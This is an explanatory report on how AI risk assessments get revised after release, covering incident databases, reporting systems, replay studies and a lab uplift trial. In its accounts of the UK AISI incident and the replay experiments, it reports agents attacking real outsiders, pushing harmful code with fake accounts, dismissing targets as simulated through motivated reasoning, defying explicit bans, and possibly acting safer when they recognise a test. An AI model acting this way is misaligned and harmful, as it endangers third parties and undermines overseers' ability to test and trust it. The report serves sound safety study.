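OpenAI kept its published cybersecurity rating for GPT-5.6 Sol at "High", one level below "Critical". It had chosen that rating partly because Sol could not carry out a whole attack on a well-defended target by itself. On 28 July, the company promised to review the incident under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that defines these levels. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) repeated the "High" rating on 7 August, as did the system card for that month's update. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described GPT-6 Astra as the first model the company had rated "Critical".

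A lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI and the founder of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) in July that OpenAI's models already seemed to meet the "Critical" definition. A model can meet it by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. In the incident, the agents had worked for days without human direction and combined several previously unknown flaws.

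The case is stronger for the unreleased research model that drove most of the attack than for Sol. Sol's agents repeated one of the attacks and copied some private test data, which is compatible with the system card's finding. The research model has no system card, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have explained in public why the model fell short of "Critical". An explanation would have been useful because the incident also raised a problem with the tests. The agents shared discoveries and computing power across separate test runs, and OpenAI says this let them do far more than any one could have done alone. A rating based on single agents may therefore be accurate for one agent but underestimate what a group can do.

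OpenAI revised other parts of its approach. It now monitors all training and testing that involves tools for models at least as capable as Sol, and it plans to rewrite the framework. It also built a test of whether a model will attack the systems around it, and found that this tendency could be more than 100 times lower when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. The incident is therefore a reason to raise the estimated risk from internal testing much more than the risk from ordinary customer use.

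Other developers have had similar problems. In August, Meta disclosed that a model under development had broken into another organisation's system after an outside testing company made a configuration error, as *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reports.

### What the records leave out

OpenAI's forecasts leave out users who don't let it use their data to improve its models, and these users may differ from those who do. Suppose 60% of users agree and their conversations go wrong 20 times in 100,000, while the other 40% have more sensitive conversations that go wrong 60 times in 100,000. The overall rate is then 36 per 100,000, almost twice what the company measures. OpenAI's replay study also left out business customers, who are probably the most likely to run agents on important systems.

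Privacy is a good reason for many of these gaps. To estimate how many users are suicidal, software has to examine some of their most private messages. Keeping conversations for longer makes it possible to search them later, but it also leaves more for thieves to steal and courts to demand. Test transcripts seldom contain anything private about users, so a developer has little reason to delete them. Anthropic could find the January incident in August only because it still had the transcripts.

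Sometimes a company thinks it is monitoring activity when it isn't, as with the unfiltered contractor chats at Anthropic that The Next Web described. A filter that isn't running raises no alarms, so a monthly count of alarms would have looked normal. A company can guard against this by occasionally sending a test message that the filter should catch.

The developer of an open-weight model has no records of how other people use it. Businesses that run such models may have useful logs, but Rao and colleagues list poor sharing of information about data, model components and incidents as a problem for every kind of monitoring.

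Finally, the developer decides what to look for and what to publish, and it may lose customers or face new regulation if the results are bad. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki, and that OpenAI had not disclosed the incident. Still, developers sometimes publish facts that hurt them. Anthropic reported break-ins that the victims it reached had not noticed, and OpenAI admitted that its staff had seen warning signs in May.

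Outsiders can trust such findings more if someone independent has seen the records. METR and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's models and published their own report. Anthropic's agreement with METR initially runs for eight weeks. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

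## Incident databases and what their counts mean

Outsiders who can't see a developer's records can consult public databases of AI incidents. These cover many companies and countries, so they are good for finding harms that a risk assessment left out. They are much less useful for estimating how common a harm is, because the number of entries depends heavily on who was looking and what they decided to count.

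### Three databases

Sean McGregor, a machine-learning engineer, started the AI Incident Database as a spreadsheet in late 2018. Aviation and nuclear power had long recorded their failures in order to learn from them, and McGregor writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that AI companies were repeating one another's mistakes because they had no such record. Anyone can submit a news article or other report. Human editors review submissions and give each event an incident number, which may cover several reports. The database held 6,173 reports in May 2026 (McGregor, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, 2026), and its incident numbers had reached 1,828 by mid-November.

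The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* automatically gathers news articles, groups those about the same event, and labels the event an incident or a hazard, with an AI-generated explanation. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the incidents in the AI Incident Database. It adds no cases of its own, so a pattern that appears in both the tracker and the database is only one piece of evidence.

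| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of cases | Public submissions and the editors' own research | News articles | The AI Incident Database |
| Who decides what to include | Human editors | Software | The same human editors |
| Who classifies | People and software | Software | A language model |
| Size | Incident numbers up to 1,828 (mid-November 2026) | About 19,565 incidents and hazards (2 December 2026) | Depends on the AI Incident Database |

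According to MIT's classifications, people caused about half of the incidents intentionally, and the most common purpose of the AI systems involved was to make deepfake videos. Only 2% of incidents happened before a system was deployed. That figure probably reflects what outsiders can see more than where harm occurs, since even Anthropic didn't know for months about the break-ins during its own tests.

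### Why the counts rise

Booth (2026) reports in *Time* that reports in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 figure passed the 2024 total by October. Growth has continued. Based on the incident numbers in its quarterly summaries, the database added 101 incidents from August to October 2025, 108 from November to January, 109 from February to April 2026 and 148 from May to July. The editors then added about 210 more by mid-November, or roughly 60 a month, compared with 34 a month a year earlier.

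Greater use explains some of this. It also explains why the number of failures in chatbot conversations about self-harm rose while the share of conversations that went wrong fell. McGregor gives the example of self-driving cars, which are becoming more common and safer per mile. ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022, so chatbot use must have grown much faster than 50% a year over the period Booth describes. Harm per conversation may therefore have fallen even as reports rose.

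Editors' choices also affect the counts. Atherton (2026), who writes the database's *AI Incident Roundup*, noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo and then searched back through the local press for earlier cases. As a result, at least 15 of the 148 incidents added from May to July come from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. The search was worthwhile because foreign media had mostly ignored these cases, but a chart of incidents by country would now make Kosovo look unusually dangerous. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as measures of how often harm occurred.

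An incident can also enter the database long after it happened. The same batch includes a failed earthquake alert from 2023 and a wrongful arrest from 2021, but leaves out several notable events involving AI agents in late July because the editors had not yet processed them. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the totals for past years keep changing. The latest year is usually the least complete, so a fall at the end of a chart may disappear a year later.

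Press attention has a larger effect on the OECD monitor because all of its cases come from the news. Between mid-September and 2 December 2026, its total grew from about 17,629 to 19,565, or about 25 entries a day, while the AI Incident Database added about two a day. The OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. But that share also falls when journalists write more about AI companies' products and stock prices, so the decline doesn't show that AI is getting safer.

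Even the unit of counting can vary. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025. Only six of the 12 concerned individual people. Three were safety tests that had provoked bad answers, and three were general accounts, including one based on OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. An automated script estimated that the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Harm therefore rose sixfold between the two years if measured in incidents, but by a factor of at least 5,000 if measured in estimated harms.

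Mengesha and colleagues use database counts only as a lower bound on the number of harms, which is reasonable if the entries are true. In July, however, the OECD monitor classified an anonymous, unverified claim as an incident. The claim was that Claude Fable 5 had replaced most of a company's software developers.

### How a risk report became a hazard

The OECD monitor also has an entry for Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company raised its rating for misaligned models from "very low" to "low". OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* summarises the news that Anthropic had an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5 and was more worried about misalignment and cyberattacks. The monitor labels this a hazard because the model could plausibly lead to harm but had not yet done so.

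The label fits the OECD's definition, but the only new event was a company publishing its opinion of a risk. Anyone who raised their own estimate because the number of hazards was rising would be counting Anthropic's estimate as evidence, along with the real break-ins that had prompted it. A company that kept its opinion private would not have added to the count.

This entry is not unusual. Of the nine entries dated 2 December on the monitor's main page, five were warnings or advice, including Elon Musk's remark that AI could cause human extinction and a talk to students by the Greek prime minister about deepfakes. Another concerned Anthropic's settlement with authors over pirated books, which had been public since 2025 but was back in the news because of a Croatian novelist. The monitor is a useful index of what worries the press. To correct a risk estimate with it, a reader has to leave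 out the hazards, open the remaining entries, and check when each event happened and whether it is new.

### MIT's test of automated classification

With dozens of new incidents a month, people can't easily classify them all by hand. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that tested whether language models can classify incidents as well as experts. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports on 10 incidents and classified each by five schemes: the severity of ten types of harm, the risk level under the EU's AI Act, the cause, the general type of risk, and a more specific subtype. They worked separately, then discussed their disagreements and agreed on final labels. Eight language models classified the same incidents.

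The two experts often disagreed. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.31 on severity, which statisticians usually call "fair", and 0.56 on EU risk level. Weighted kappa is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and it penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

Several models did at least as well as this on severity, cause and general type of risk. On EU risk level, four of the eight models agreed with the final labels less often than expected by chance. The team then asked Claude Opus 4.6 to study the models' mistakes and propose clearer instructions. With the new instructions, Opus 4.6 equalled or beat the human level of agreement on all five schemes.

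That result is encouraging but weak. The team improved the instructions using the same 10 incidents it then scored the model on, so the final score may partly reflect a fit to those cases. The sample is also so small that a model that gets 8 of 10 incidents right could have a true accuracy anywhere from 44% to 97%.

The comparison also favours the models, because the team compared each model with the experts' final labels but compared the experts with each other. Suppose two experts are each right 80% of the time and make unrelated mistakes. They will both be right only 64% of the time, so they may agree on little more than that. If the final labels are correct, a model that is also right 80% of the time will match them 80% of the time, so it will seem better than the experts when it is only as good.

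MIT plans a larger study with some incidents held back for testing. For now, its charts of the types of harm are probably more reliable than its charts of severity, because the experts barely agreed on how severe the harms were.

### How medicine finds signals without knowing exposure

Drug regulators have worked with incomplete reports for decades. In 1937 more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine its maker had never tested for safety. Gailmard and colleagues describe how that disaster led to a law requiring evidence of safety before a drug goes on sale, and how a 1962 law made companies report adverse reactions once a drug was on sale. Today manufacturers must send the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reports of adverse events, meaning harmful events that follow the use of a product, whether or not the product caused them. Doctors and patients may also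 send reports voluntarily.

Each report names a drug and a reaction, but the collected reports don't show how many people took the drug without trouble. Analysts therefore compare reports with other reports. The simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio, which divides the share of a product's reports that mention a problem by the share of reports on other products that mention it. Suppose a shared database of complaints about AI models contains these reports:

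| | Reports that mention data loss | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 30 | 300 | 10% |
| Other models | 100 | 5,000 | 2% |

Data loss makes up 10% of the complaints about the new model and 2% of the comparison complaints, a ratio of 5. The 95% interval runs from about 3.4 to 7.4, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Drug-safety analysts often treat a ratio as a signal worth investigating if it is at least 2, is statistically significant, and is based on three or more cases.

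The method doesn't need usage figures because heavier use raises both numbers in a share in proportion. If twice as many people had used the new model, the database would have about 60 reports of data loss among 600 complaints, and the share would still be 10%. A general reluctance to report also leaves the share unchanged, as long as it applies equally to every kind of problem.

### What the ratio cannot prove

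A ratio of 5 means that data loss makes up five times as large a share of complaints about the new model as about the others, not that the new model loses data five times as often. Suppose people used the new model for 150 million sessions and the others for 500 million. Both then have 0.2 reports of data loss per million sessions. The ratio is 5 only because users made fewer complaints of other kinds about the new model, 1.8 per million sessions compared with 9.8. An otherwise better model can therefore look more dangerous by this measure. A model that fails twice as often in every way looks no worse, because each kind of failure keeps its usual share of the complaints and the ratio stays at 1.

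The comparison group can also be misleading. Unlike a simple chatbot, a coding agent can delete files, so data loss will make up a larger share of complaints about almost any coding agent. A fairer comparison would use only other coding agents with similar permissions. A report can also attribute damage to a model that didn't cause it, as with the files that vanished from a Mac before Codex first ran.

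Publicity distorts the ratio because it encourages people to report one problem and not the rest. Suppose a story about deleted files goes viral and 60 more users of the new model report old losses. Data loss then accounts for 90 of the model's 360 reports, or 25%, and the ratio jumps from 5 to 12.5, although the model hasn't changed. If the story is instead about a competitor and produces 400 extra reports of data loss there, the comparison share rises to 500 of 5,400, and the new model's ratio falls to about 1.1, so the original signal almost disappears. An analyst can recalculate the ratio with only the reports that arrived before the story if the database records the date of each report.

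A high ratio is therefore a reason to look for better evidence. In medicine, the next step may be a system such as the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which uses medical records to compare vaccinated people with others. For an AI model, the next step would be to search the developer's session logs.

Nobody can yet do this calculation well with the public AI databases. Editors and journalists choose the cases, so the shares reflect their interests, and many entries don't identify the model. For example, the AI Incident Database's entry 1828 concerns AI agents that attempted to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, during a safety test by the company Trajectory Labs. Epoch AI did not name the models because it had not verified which they were. The entry is good evidence that current models sometimes attempt such exploits, but it can't change the estimate for any particular model.

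### Proposals for a reporting system

Gailmard and colleagues reviewed 21 studies and compared 11 existing systems, and they propose a government incident reporting system modelled on those in medicine, transport and cybersecurity. AI developers would have to report a short list of severe events, such as safety-critical failures and security breaches. Users and companies that build on the models could report less serious problems voluntarily. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) had earlier proposed combining mandatory and voluntary reporting. Gailmard and colleagues' system would start with narrow definitions and widen them later, and it would not punish companies that report promptly and honestly. It would use existing channels where possible, so reports of a faulty AI medical device would go to the FDA.

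The proposal acknowledges that incident reports can't show the size of a risk without figures on how much people use each model. This is its biggest gap as a way to correct risk assessments. Requiring developers to also give the regulator monthly session counts would add little work, since they already have the numbers, and would let analysts calculate reports per million sessions instead of relying on proportions.

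*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, breaks the design into seven choices: the goal, who reports to whom, the type of incident, how close to harm an event must come to be reported, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens to a report. The goal affects most of the other choices. A system can help an industry learn from failures or hold companies responsible for them, but few do both well, because people who expect punishment tend not to report failures. Wei and Heim suggest that a country may need separate systems for the two purposes.

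An incident reporting system also has to collect reports from the people who know about a failure. In a European Commission survey that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a product problem told the shop or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. A public agency that waited for users to write in would miss most complaints, so the companies that run chatbots and agents need their own reporting forms and should be required to pass serious cases on to the agency.

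### Mandatory or voluntary, public or confidential

Mandatory reporting produces more reports about serious events. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers file 90% of the reports in the FDA's main medical device database because the law requires it. They also cite a study that found an average of 10.1% fewer identity theft complaints in US states that made companies report data breaches to the attorney general. The threat of having to report a breach may have led companies to protect data better.

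However, companies exploit vague rules. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole. AI developers would have similar opportunities. Anthropic at first described its models' break-ins as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Under a rule that covered only alignment failures, that description could have determined whether Anthropic had to report the break-ins.

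A duty limited to severe harm also leaves out most of the useful evidence. In one hospital study, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Trusted voluntary systems can collect these near misses. The best example is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since it began in 1975. NASA runs it and removes identifying details, and with some exceptions the aviation regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. But a railway version, also run by NASA, attracted only 23 of about 800 US railway companies. AI may be closer to the railways, since developers compete fiercely and already keep technical details secret.

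Fear of lawsuits is another obstacle. According to McGregor, a victim's lawyers would want to obtain an honest internal account of what went wrong, so the companies that understand AI failures best are the most reluctant to write them down. He advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability, and governments to begin with security incidents, which companies are more used to sharing. The first suggestion may make products safer, but it wouldn't help anyone outside the company correct a published risk estimate.

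Confidential reporting encourages candour. In a survey of healthcare workers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. Public reporting lets outsiders check the regulator's conclusions. For example, independent researchers have used the FDA's public data to look for dangerous drug reactions. The aviation system combines the two by publishing incidents without identifying who reported them.

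That compromise is harder for AI. A pilot is one of many thousands, but only a few companies make the most capable models, so a detailed account would often reveal the developer even without a name. A reader who wants to revise the estimate for one model also needs to know which model failed. It might work to protect the employee or user who reports an incident, but publish the model, its version and its permissions. Companies would probably dislike this, which is a reason to require it for severe events and leave near misses confidential.

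Incident reports also need investigation. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) attributes much of aviation's progress to shared databases that contain the findings of specialist investigators. AI incident databases consist mostly of press coverage, which often describes the damage well but explains the cause poorly.

### Open models and agents

Most of these proposals assume that a large developer can see what its models do. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that this assumption is becoming less useful. They respond to a New York law that applies to developers whose models need a great deal of computing power to train. Because a small model can still be dangerous as an agent, they would base coverage on how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it has. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026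 that freely available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

The developer of an open model usually can't observe such an incident, so Matias and Zhang want reports from every stage between the developer and the user. They also want reporting to require few resources, with common standards for reports and their analysis, and strict rules on conflicts of interest. They add that training by trial and error can reward models for misleading the people who test them or investigate incidents, and that scientists have no reliable way to prevent this. Anthropic came to think it had relied too heavily on Mythos 5's own account of a break-in, which supports their concern.

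The argument for independent reporting is strong, but the reports will be hard to get. Someone who releases a worm won't file one, so most would have to come from victims, security firms and hosting companies. These reporters can describe the damage and often the method, but they may have no way to tell which model was used.

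## Controlled studies made after release

Users' reports, incident databases and developers' logs record events that nobody set up as experiments. A session that went wrong usually differs in several ways from one that didn't, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered. A controlled study changes one thing on purpose and keeps the rest the same. Researchers can look for the cause of a failure by replaying a recorded session from some point with part of the record edited. They can measure how much a model adds to what people can do by running a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the model.

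### Replaying the UK institute's incident

In late July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing how well AI agents could break into a simulated network. It ran one evaluation 122 times across several models and found that in 10 of those runs an agent had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted harmful code to a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, then used fake accounts to press for its approval. Nobody approved the code, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

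According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs. That rate doesn't apply to customers, because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the usual cyber safeguards. Some of the tasks were also faulty, because their instructions put the network needed for the intended solution off limits, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of the 10 runs with those instructions.

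It was unclear from the records why Mythos 5 had attacked an outsider. In its reasoning, the model called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in August the institute's researchers were still unsure when the model had understood that its actions were real. Clearer information might prevent a repeat if the model had mistaken real people for simulated ones, but the danger extends to many more situations if it would have attacked them even knowing they were real.

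Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by changing what the model knew. In a long session, the software periodically condenses earlier work into a summary, and the model continues from that summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. The model continued its task from each edited summary while another program simulated the results of its actions. The researchers ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, or 225 per model. Separately, they asked the model direct questions about the maintainer.

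With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But it still attacked, and in all 25 continuations with 16 clarifications it either prepared or attempted an attack. By the rule of three, the chance that it would stop at that level is probably below 12%. When the researchers also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 continuations, which is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 31%.

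A mistaken belief can't be the whole explanation, because the attacks continued when the model's answers no longer contained the mistake. The explicit ban made a large difference, so it is worth telling an agent what it must leave alone. But the ban still failed about one time in eight, which makes it a poor safeguard against severe harm.

The researchers also asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real and listed 15 kinds of bad argument in the answers. In a common one, the model took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a planted character, though many human programmers keep such a file in their projects. Mythos 5 used bad arguments more often than the other models in the comparison, and all of its bad arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. It reached that conclusion more often as an attack went on. Yet when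 another model graded the new evidence in 25 of these runs, it found that the evidence pointed the other way in 18 and was neutral in 6. Ordinary mistakes would presumably have supported both conclusions, so Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", probably aimed at finishing the task.

Most of this evidence comes from the model's own words. One copy's answers to questions may not explain why another copy acts as it does during a task, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no clear way to verify either the answers or the reasoning. The finding that the attacks continued is therefore better supported than the explanation for it.

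Anthropic had used the same technique on the break-ins it found in its own test records, and the replays showed that similar failures had different causes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. In another incident, an internal research model stopped as soon as it realised its target was real. But when Anthropic reran that session from various points, the model carried on attacking in most of the reruns, so the original run had made it look more careful than it was.

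### Better training or better recognition of tests

Järviniemi and colleagues also wrote 100 new scenarios to find out whether the July attack was a freak event, and tested eight models on them, again with simulated results. Each scenario gave the model a permitted target and a history of failed attempts to reach it.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider | Main reason the model gave when it didn't |
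|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
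| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked difficult, so it might behave worse where an attack is easy. Opus 4.8 may also behave worse than its score suggests, because it ran out of space for its reasoning in 153 of its 200 runs.

Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that improved training may have contributed, while the institute can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test. The possibility of an alignment test came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs, and much more often in that of the newer Claude models.

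Recognition could explain the whole difference only if it were remarkably effective. If Mythos 5.1 had the same underlying tendency as Mythos 5, it would have had to notice the test and hold back in about 199 of every 200 runs in which it would otherwise have attacked. Anthropic also has some direct evidence for its explanation. When it added more alignment exercises to a model's training, the model showed less biased reasoning on a test kept out of that training. Both causes probably contribute, but nobody has measured how much each does.

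A replay can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that correctly concludes its environment is fake may attack more freely than it would in a real one. In 89% of GPT-6 Astra's runs, its reasoning described the results of its actions as fabricated, so its rate of 32% is hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence. That seems right, because when Mythos 5 attacked real people in July, it also described its targets as simulated.

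The rates depend heavily on the scenario. In Anthropic's replication of one of its own incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. That is 30 times Opus 5's rate in the institute's scenarios and 100 times Mythos 5.1's. Both models also frequently continued the attack in the institute's replay of the July session, probably partly because a replay starts with the attack already under way. XenoSpectrum reports that models were less likely to attack if they recognised the harm early, but almost never stopped once an attack had begun.

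Mythos 5 did worst in each of these comparisons, so the ranking is much more trustworthy than the rates. Someone revising an assessment could reasonably raise their estimate of how likely Mythos 5 is to overstep its limits, and put less weight on its stated belief that a target is simulated. But the rates all come from hacking exercises with the safeguards off, and Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

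### A trial with 153 novices

A replay shows what a model does, but estimates of some of the gravest risks depend on what people can do with its help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory. The study recruited 153 people in the Boston area with no more than two weeks of relevant hands-on lab experience. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in four-hour sessions on five tasks that represent the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They had equipment and safety training but no instructions.

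The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the people who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
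| Grew cells successfully | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.60) |
| Grew cells, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 (1.02 to 1.60) |
| Typical task, from a model of all five tasks | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

More than two thirds of the people with AI learned to grow cells, but more than half of those without it did too. AI therefore accounts for at most a modest part of the success. Without the comparison group, the result would have sounded alarming.

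AI gave no significant advantage on the main outcome, but the interval is wide enough that AI could have cut people's chances to a quarter or multiplied them by 2.6. The trial was too small because the work was harder than the researchers expected. They had assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. With the success rate they actually saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

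Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. The AI group successfully grew cells about six days sooner. The share of people who reached a step was higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 steps tracked across the later four tasks. The estimate for a typical task implies an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered outcome.

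The benefit was smaller than one might expect from the models' high scores on written biology tests. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not recognise these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. Hong and colleagues also suspect that some participants were not skilled enough at prompting to get the best out of the models, although people who used AI more did not do better at growing cells.

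### The safeguards of May 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on stricter safeguards as a precaution. These included filters to block help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction, and tighter protection against theft of the model. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such a weapon, but it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need the safeguards.

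Opus 4 was one of the models in the trial, which began about a month later, so the trial is a fairly direct check on that worry. Nine people completed the core tasks, and four of them had AI. If AI makes no difference, a split like this is about 2.4 times as likely as it would be if AI doubled the odds of success, and about six times as likely as it would be if AI tripled them. Someone who had thought there was a 30% chance that AI doubled the odds and a 70% chance that it made no difference should lower the 30% to about 15%.

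That is a real reduction, but it doesn't show that the safeguards were a mistake. If missing a danger is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, 15% is still far above the threshold for acting. Anthropic acted because it couldn't rule out the danger, and the trial doesn't rule it out either, since its results are compatible with a 2.6-fold increase in success.

Most participants were undergraduates, and about four fifths came from scientific or technical fields, so they resembled the people with basic training that Anthropic was worried about. The trial provides no evidence about trained biologists, who can spot a model's errors and ask better questions. It might also understate what a determined group could do with more time, because participants worked alone and couldn't study between sessions. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work, so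 completing the tasks falls far short of making a weapon. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results to estimate the worst case.

The trial is a good reason to lower the estimated uplift that mid-2025 models give novices, but a weak reason to lower the estimate for later models. It is also a good reason to be sceptical when someone infers laboratory skill from a written test. Anthropic's judgement in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training doesn't contradict the trial, because that model is more than a year newer than the ones tested.

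### What carries over to the next model

Such gaps are hard to avoid. The paper is dated 18 February 2026, almost six months after the last laboratory session on 22 August 2025. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out during the trial, so participants had them only for the last few weeks or days. By January 2026, before the results appeared, Anthropic was testing an early version of Opus 4.6. The replay of the July incident took less than three months, but Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 by the time the institute published the replay.

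Evidence that a model can help people usually applies to its successor too. If the 2025 models helped novices grow cells sooner, later models probably help at least as much, provided their knowledge of biology is at least as good and their safeguards don't block the questions. Evidence that a model can't help goes out of date much faster. For example, the 2.6-fold upper limit applies to the models and users in the trial, and a better model could exceed it.

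The reasons people failed can indicate which results will go out of date first. Newer models may well stop giving wrong DNA sequences, but poor manual skill will hold novices back for longer unless models become much better at guiding people with pictures and video.

The results from the internet-only group don't depend on any AI model, so researchers could give a new model to another 77 people and compare them with the original 76, which would save half the work. This assumes similar volunteers, tasks and laboratory conditions. Also, only five people in the original group finished, so the true success rate without AI could be anywhere from about 2% to 15%. Including at least a small new comparison group would be better.

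Tendencies carry over from one model to the next less reliably than abilities because training can move them in either direction. In the institute's 100 scenarios, the rate of attacks rose from 0% to 7% to 32% across GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, but fell from 60% to 0.3% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. In both cases, the old model's rate would have been a very poor estimate of the new model's.

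Researchers can reuse a test on a later model more easily than they can apply the earlier result to it. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how the institute tested that model for the behaviour before its public release, little more than a month after the July incident. Anthropic has added a faulty hacking exercise with no permitted solution to its own pre-release tests. Researchers can learn about a successor this way without waiting for another incident, if the scenario still resembles the way people use the model and the model doesn't recognise it. Recognition becomes more likely with each reuse, especially once descriptions of the test are public and can end up in training data. A developer that reports a falling rate of the behaviour on such a test should also report the rate on new scenarios that the model can't have seen.

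## How published assessments have been revised

Developers have changed few of their published ratings after a release, and changes in wording have not reliably reflected changes in risk. Anthropic's record is the fullest because it rated one kind of risk in at least five documents between October 2025 and August 2026.

### Five ratings of misalignment

The assessments rate the risk that a model will use its access inside a company or government to make a later catastrophe much more likely, for example by distorting safety research. Anthropic called this risk "sabotage" in February and "misalignment in high-stakes settings" in August. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gave the earliest of these ratings, as practice for later reports.

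| Date | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Those in use in summer 2025 | "very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Mainly Claude Opus 4.6 | "very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | "very low" |
| August 2026 | Mainly Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | "low" |

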